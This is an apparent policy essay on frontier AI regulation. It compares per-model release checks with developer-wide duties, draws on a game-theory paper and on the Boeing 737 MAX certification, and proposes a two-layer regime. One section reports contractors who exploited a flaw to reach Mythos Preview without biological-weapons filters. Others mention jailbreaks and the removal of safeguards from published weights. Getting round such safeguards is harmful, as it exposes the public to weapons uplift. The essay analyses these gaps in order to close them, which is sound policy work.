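Developers increasingly give their most dangerous capabilities to a few customers first. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a model similar to Mythos Preview for a small set of companies in its "Trusted Access for Cyber" programme. In September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, so OpenAI would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

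A law that covered only products for the general public would apply to Astra's public version and leave out the more dangerous one. The risk from that version would go uncounted, even though the developer had acted sensibly by restricting it. Sometimes the government asks for the restriction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a limited rollout in June that Sam Altman told employees was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach.

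Restricting access to a model also limits risk only if the restriction holds. In April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models. The Next Web reports that they used it on models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could reach included Mythos Preview, with no filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the weights. An evaluator who tested Mythos Preview on the assumption that only approved organisations could use it would have been wrong about who had access.

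### Older models in service

If a law makes each new model expensive to approve, developers may keep selling old ones for longer. The EU AI Act temporarily allows this by giving providers extra time to bring models already on the market into compliance.

The comparison with used cars is weak because an old car usually burns more fuel than its replacement, while an old model usually has fewer dangerous capabilities than its successor. A delay that keeps customers on the old model may therefore reduce the risk of misuse. It increases risk when the new model would have had better safeguards or made fewer serious mistakes. Newer models don't always have better safeguards, as GPT-4.1's weak result on one jailbreak test showed.

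An old model can also become more dangerous after its release, as people find new jailbreaks and build better software for running it as an agent. If a developer tested a model only once, in 2025, the test would not cover jailbreaks and software that came later.

A developer can solve much of this problem in a way that carmakers can't, because it can withdraw an old model from its own computers in a day. A regulator only has to make sure that someone keeps checking the old models. Anthropic's first company-wide risk report, in February 2026, listed all Claude models by release date. A rule that applied only to new releases would not have required such a list.

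### Weights that other people run

The used-car comparison is too mild for published weights, because the developer can't recall them and copies can last indefinitely, whereas even the oldest cars are eventually scrapped.

Strict rules for hosted models could send some users to downloaded ones. If a developer's filters block a criminal, the criminal can try an open model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. The developer's measured risk would then fall by more than the risk to the public. The size of the difference depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones, because a criminal gains nothing by switching to a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

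*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines firms that modify another company's model. These downstream developers may train the model further or connect it to new tools. They can increase risk by making it more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and they may do so by accident. For example, a company that trains a model to be better at laboratory work for honest customers might also make it better at helping someone build a weapon. The risk is greater when the original model is very capable or its weights are public.

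Neither side is well placed to prevent this. The original developer can't predict every modification, and the firm that makes one may not know enough about the underlying model to test it properly. There are also too many downstream developers, from individuals to large corporations, for a regulator to treat them all like frontier companies. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer, such as limiting which modifications customers can make. They would regulate downstream firms directly only where those firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

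That order makes sense for hosted models. Before releasing a model's weights, the original developer also has to test what a determined person could turn the model into.

### Contractors and affiliates

A company can also give work to other firms. If the firm is an affiliate, the law can count the two together, as Ball's draft bill does. An independent contractor is harder to cover, because it may have close access to a model without belonging to the company that trained it.

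For example, about 50,000 contractors had access that bypassed Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. The Next Web reports that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic plans for. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs, so Anthropic could find problems later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

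When Anthropic finally reviewed the conversations, an AI model flagged 1,197 of them as high-risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it expects there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

Anthropic published its February risk report while this gap was open. The report covered the whole company, but nobody had thought to include the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". A company-wide rule therefore does not guarantee that the company will count everything, and an outside inspector would need to look for access routes missing from the company's own list.

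### When a weak rule lowers safety

Regulating one firm can also lead another to do less on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use.

In the simplest version, the generalist first brings the product to safety level x, and the specialist then raises it to a final level y. Reaching x costs the generalist x², and raising it to y costs the specialist (y − x)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals y. Suppose the two firms split the revenue equally.

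Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. The generalist contributes because if it added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist's share of the revenue would fall to 0.125.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The generalist can then spend nothing on safety and rely on the law to make the specialist provide it. The specialist pays 0.49², or about 0.240, and receives 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The generalist earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. The product's safety is now 0.49, lower than without the rule.

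By the same arithmetic, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this example, and a minimum of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't lower it, because the product must be at least as safe as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. Their proof assumes quadratic costs like these, but they expect the result to extend to other cost functions.

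Rules on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The firms could not rely on each other to reach this result without the law, because once the generalist had spent its money, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised.

The paper has no data on real companies, and its result requires that customers pay for safety. They probably pay for a model that makes fewer factual errors, but they have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a terrorist. If nobody was paying for that protection, a weak rule would displace little voluntary effort. The EU and California also place their main duties for frontier models on the company that trains the model, so their laws don't fit the paper's conditions. A weak standard that applied only to firms selling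 medical chatbots would fit them much better.

### What each kind of rule leaves out

In this table, a release-based rule means a check on each model when the developer first offers it to outsiders. A portfolio rule covers all the developer's models.

| Where the risk is | Does a release-based per-model rule cover it? | Does a portfolio rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside the company | No | Yes |
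| Models for selected customers | Only if any outside access counts as release | Yes |
| Older models the developer still runs | Not after the first check | Yes |
| Contractors' access with weaker safeguards | Usually not | Yes, if the company or an inspector finds it |
| Published weights | At release, but not afterwards | Only if they still count after publication |
| Models that independent firms modify | Only if the modified version counts as a new model | No |
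| Looser safeguards for users in some places | Yes, if it covers every version | Yes, but a fleet average would let other users offset them |

A portfolio rule is clearly better for risks inside the company. It does little about independent firms, and a limit on total risk could create a new form of leakage. In the earlier example, developer B had to withdraw five of its ten models to get under such a limit. If the law counted only models that B runs, B could publish the weights of those five and stop hosting them. Its official total would fall below 2 percent, but anyone could download the five models and remove their safeguards. To prevent this, the limit would have to keep counting published weights against the developer that released them, probably permanently.

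## Combining per-model limits with developer-wide duties

A safety check at release misses models that are never released, and a rule about the company as a whole can miss one dangerous model among many safe ones. A legislature can combine the two by setting a minimum standard for every model and placing separate duties on the developer, as aviation law does for aircraft and their makers.

### A floor for every model

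Before releasing a model or putting it to serious internal use, a developer would have to show that the model met a minimum standard by itself. The standard would cover harms such as those from biological weapons or loss of control, where one model's safety can't offset another's danger. The law would therefore not let developers meet the standard by averaging across models or using credits, as with the fuel-economy minimum for domestic cars.

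Release would include previews and access for selected customers. "Serious internal use" is harder to define. It could mean that the model writes code the company runs, produces training data for other models, or acts on the company's systems without a person approving each step. A model that a few researchers are studying on an isolated computer wouldn't count.

The evaluator would test the weights together with the safeguards and tools that a particular group of users gets. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share weights, but each would need its own result. For internal use, the developer could skip most tests of customer misuse but would have to show that it could detect and stop misbehavior by the model. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the evaluator would first try to remove the safeguards, because people who download the model can do that too.

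An outside evaluator would choose and run the tests, and the regulator could block a model that failed. The developer could then add safeguards, restrict access or keep working on the model, but it could not cite its other models to offset the failure.

### Duties on the company

The second layer would start with an inventory of every model the company runs or stores, who can access each one, and which other models it can call. Anthropic's contractor gap lasted eleven months partly because nobody had thought to list that access route. The company would also have to protect its model weights and research secrets, vet its staff, and report incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention one other possible requirement, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

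Every six months, the developer would report on all its models together. For each kind of harm, it would argue in writing that the combined risk was acceptable, say which failures could affect several models at once, and describe how it had tested models that work together. An outside reviewer would publish an opinion on the argument. Illinois already requires large developers to use outside evaluators, according to CSIS, while California and New York dropped that requirement from their bills.

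In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar combination in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The company would have to publish system cards for some releases and a risk report at least every six months, maintain a security programme, and have an independent evaluator review its risk assessments. Anthropic would be subject to such a law, so the proposal is evidence of what one large developer thinks is acceptable.

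The proposal has gaps that a floor would close. It requires a system card only for general access, so a restricted release like Mythos Preview might not need one. Even a generally available model needs a card only if it is materially more capable than its predecessors in some area of risk or has materially weaker safeguards. A company could therefore keep adding models of equal capability without publishing a card for any of them. The risk report would cover all models offered to outsiders, but internal models only if they were substantially riskier.

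### A possible limit on total risk

Neither the per-model limits nor the developer-wide duties would stop a company from adding one barely acceptable model after another. A limit on total risk would, but nobody can estimate the risks well enough to enforce a cap of, say, 2 percent a year.

A regulator could enforce a cruder limit by freezing new releases when an outside reviewer judged the combined risk too high. Anthropic's proposal includes an optional version of this. If a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a developer's models posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", an agency could stop the developer from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem. Under one of the suggested safeguards against overreach, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, so a lenient evaluator could prevent a freeze.

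A freeze also gives the developer a reason to write a reassuring report, so the reviewer's rating, not the developer's, should decide whether one applies. In the meantime, developers could submit numerical ranges for their total risk without facing penalties based on them. A legislature would have better grounds for a numerical cap if several teams working separately reached similar ranges year after year, and reason to wait if their estimates differed by a factor of ten.

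### How aviation divides the work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacturer's production. An airline's good record with one aircraft type does not help a manufacturer certify another. The FAA also lets employees of approved manufacturers do some of the certification work under its supervision.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) recommended that manufacturers have a safety team independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design. It suggested that manufacturers could do this through safety management systems, which are formal procedures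 for finding hazards and checking that the fixes work. In 2024 the FAA required companies that both design and build certified aircraft to have such systems.

The panel credited certification with a major part in aviation's safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. This record is encouraging for a two-layer design, though pilots, airlines and air traffic control also contributed to it. Aircraft designers can also learn from decades of crashes, while AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes to study.

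### How the 737 MAX got through

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX, which it approved in March 2017, was the twelfth derivative of that design. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

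For the MAX, Boeing applied to amend an existing type certificate, so it did not need a new one. Under the FAA's "changed product rule", the manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and anything they affect, meet current regulations, but it does not have to reassess unaffected parts. It can ask to use older regulations where the current ones would add little safety or be impractical.

This saved Boeing a lot of work, including some that was needed. Since 1982, newly designed airliners had commonly included a system that ranks faults and warnings for the pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would cost too much for the safety it added, and the FAA granted an exception. Some experts think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion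 in both crashes.

Boeing had listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737, and the FAA had called the MAX a significant change. The international panel concluded that the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how they added up, how systems interacted or how pilots would respond. The FAA never received an assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing also made MCAS much more aggressive during development without consistently updating the safety analysis.

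A Boeing employee's summary of a 2013 meeting warned that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The team decided to describe it as part of an existing system that adjusted the aircraft's trim. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named it to regulators and called it new. Both accounts can be true, since a company can disclose a feature and still play down its importance.

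After a model passes its assessment, an AI developer might give it a new tool, let it work longer without supervision, and connect it to the company's other models, while describing each change as minor. Such changes can add up, so the regulator should compare the whole product with the last fully assessed version. The regulator should also decide for itself whether the developer can reuse old evidence, and it could require a full assessment after a fixed period, however small the changes seemed.

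Experts consistently told a separate committee, appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, that requiring a new certificate for the 737 MAX would not have led to more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. If they were right, a regulator that doesn't understand a product will miss the danger whether the company applies for a new certificate or an amended one. The international panel still wanted criteria for deciding when an old design needs a new certificate.

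### When the company layer fails too

The FAA relied on authorised representatives, Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. An investigation by the House committee's Democratic majority staff found four instances in the MAX programme in which these representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

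In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a pilot will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. An AI law should therefore require developers to report any test that contradicts an assumption in their safety case, even if they think they have since solved the problem.

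The international panel did not object to delegation itself, but it concluded that the FAA office responsible for Boeing may have had too few specialists and that some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft. The same office had to certify designs and oversee Boeing's representatives, so the two layers depended on many of the same people, who were likely to miss the same things.

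Suppose per-model limits and developer-wide duties each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If both rely on the same developer's test and the same wrong assumption, that figure could be as high as 20 percent, in which case the second layer adds expense without catching any more dangerous models. An AI law should assign the two layers to different teams, and at least one team should run its own tests rather than rely on the developer's.

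Company duties can also turn into paperwork. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry had allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An inspector who only checks that a developer has written its six-monthly report would encourage the same habit.

### What developers A and B would do

In the earlier example, developer A's riskiest model has a yearly risk of 1 percent, and the developer's total risk is about 1.25 percent. Developer B has ten models at 0.4 percent each, for a total of about 3.9 percent. The limit is 0.5 percent for a single model or for the average across models, and 2 percent for the total. The table lists the predicted cheapest response to each rule, assuming the law has the usual loopholes and the company cares only about cost.

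| Rule | Developer | Cheapest response | Does total risk fall? | Evidence from cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-model rule | A | Alter or relabel the 1% model so that it gets an easier test | No, it stays at 1.25% | Strong: the PT Cruiser, the Outback and Japan's weight thresholds |
| Per-model rule | B | Change nothing, and add models at 0.4% | No, an eleventh model raises it to 4.3% | Weak: limits on fuel per mile don't limit miles driven |
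| Fleet average | A | Neglect the riskiest model until its risk reaches 4.1% | No, it could rise to 4.3% | Moderate: in simulations, carmakers used spare room to sell less efficient cars |
| Fleet average | B | Let every model slip to 0.5% | No, it could rise to 4.9% | Moderate: flexible-fuel credits replaced some real improvements |
| Total-risk limit | A | Change nothing, or add a model with a risk of up to 0.76% | No, it could rise to 2% | Moderate: the same simulations of spare room |
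| Total-risk limit | B | Publish the weights of five models and stop hosting them | No, only the official total falls | Weak: used cars caused leakage, but their owners kept them on the road |
| Developer-wide duty | A | Write an undemanding policy and follow it | Probably not | None; Boeing and Fukushima are closer comparisons |
| Developer-wide duty | B | Pay the fine if that costs less than complying | No | Strong: luxury carmakers paid fines for years |

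None of these responses lowers total risk, partly because the table assumes the loopholes are open. If they were closed, the per-model rule would make A halve the risk of its worst model, lowering A's total to about 0.75 percent, and the total-risk limit would force B to reduce its total risk. The evidence is strongest for relabelling and paying fines, because carmakers did both. No company has faced a limit on total AI risk, so the prediction about publishing weights is based only on B's incentives.

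Under the two-layer design, A would have to fix its worst model. B's ten models would all pass the floor, but B would have to discuss their combined risk in its six-monthly report, so the public would at least learn that B was the more dangerous company. Only the third layer could make B reduce the risk of its existing models, for example by freezing its releases until it did.

### Too many versions and too few testers

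The most practical objection is that nobody could check every version of every model. Suppose five developers each release ten major versions a year, and a full assessment takes ten specialists four weeks. The 50 assessments would take 2,000 person-weeks, or about 43 people working all year. If each developer also updated five models every week, there would be 1,300 updates a year, and fully assessing them would take more than 1,100 people.

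The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that an early draft of the federal legislation implied about $100 million a year for the government's AI testing body. At an assumed $500,000 per specialist, including equipment and overheads, that would pay for 200 people. They could test the major versions and do some supervision, but they could not test every update. The developer would have to screen the updates itself, and the regulator could retest a random sample. A developer that had screened badly would lose the right to screen its own updates.

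Hiring those 200 people may be harder than paying for them. The institute thinks the main constraints are finding experts, who are scarce and can earn more in industry, and secure computing facilities. Many of the experts would have to come from the companies they would test, so the agency would need conflict-of-interest rules. Private evaluators could do some of the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require the government to approve these evaluators and keep the power to act when they fail. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

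Delay is the other drawback, both for developers and for defenders who need the model. Evaluators can reduce the wait by starting before training ends and reusing evidence that still applies. A deadline for the regulator would help, as long as the model could not automatically go on sale when the deadline passed. The institute suggests a time-limited extension if the regulator misses it. Some delay would remain, but it is worth accepting for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

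### Overlap, small developers and uncertain numbers

Developers could fairly complain about double regulation if they had to prove the same thing twice. This is most likely to happen with security, because a model's safety depends on how well the company protects its weights. Inspectors checking the developer-wide duties could examine security once, and the evaluators of each model could rely on their findings unless that model needed stronger protection. System cards could likewise explain only how a model changes the latest company-wide report, as Anthropic's do now.

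Company-wide duties should grow with a developer's size, since a five-person start-up doesn't need a board committee on AI risk. The per-model floor should apply regardless of size, because a small team's model can be just as useful to an attacker. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers, since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That works as long as dangerous abilities remain expensive to develop. In its own proposal, Anthropic accepts that the law may eventually need a threshold based on capability.

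The Institute for Security and Technology warns that audits and tests could act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up first reaches the frontier. The government could pay for a small company's first assessment. At the prices assumed above, 40 person-weeks would cost roughly $435,000, a large expense for a start-up but a very small one for a government worried about biological weapons. Start-ups whose models failed would still have to fix them, which might put some out of business.

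Critics are right that nobody can add up such uncertain probabilities, which rules out a strict numerical limit on total risk for now. The other two layers do not need the numbers because they rely on tests and inspections. However, the verdict on B's combined risk therefore depends on a reviewer's judgment, and another reviewer might disagree.

### The case for only one layer

A legislature could leave out the floor and rely on supervision of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to nuclear plants, which operate under constant inspection and strict safety rules. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, inspectors could work inside each one and follow a model from training to retirement, without having to decide what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of published specifications for how models should behave. The law could require that an up-to-date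 specification cover every available model and let the developer decide how to divide the models up.

This could work if the inspectors had the power to stop a release and were willing to use it. But they would need a standard for when to do so, and a written standard for each model is close to a per-model minimum requirement. Without one, a developer could argue every case afresh, and the inspectors would be under pressure from people they saw every day. According to the House investigation, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts several times.

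A legislature could instead rely only on the per-model floor. That would be simpler and cheaper, and it would avoid paying auditors to read policies that may have little effect on what a company does. If every model passed a demanding test for every form of access, weak governance would matter less. The argument is strongest for a company that only publishes weights, because an inspector has little left to supervise after publication. Such a company still needs good security before publication, in case it decides that a model is too dangerous to publish.

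For a company that hosts its models, minimum requirements for each model would not by themselves cover theft of research secrets, filters that stop running after the test, or pairs of models that are dangerous only together. A legislature could add these to the per-model test, but regulators would then have to inspect the same security team and filters for every model.
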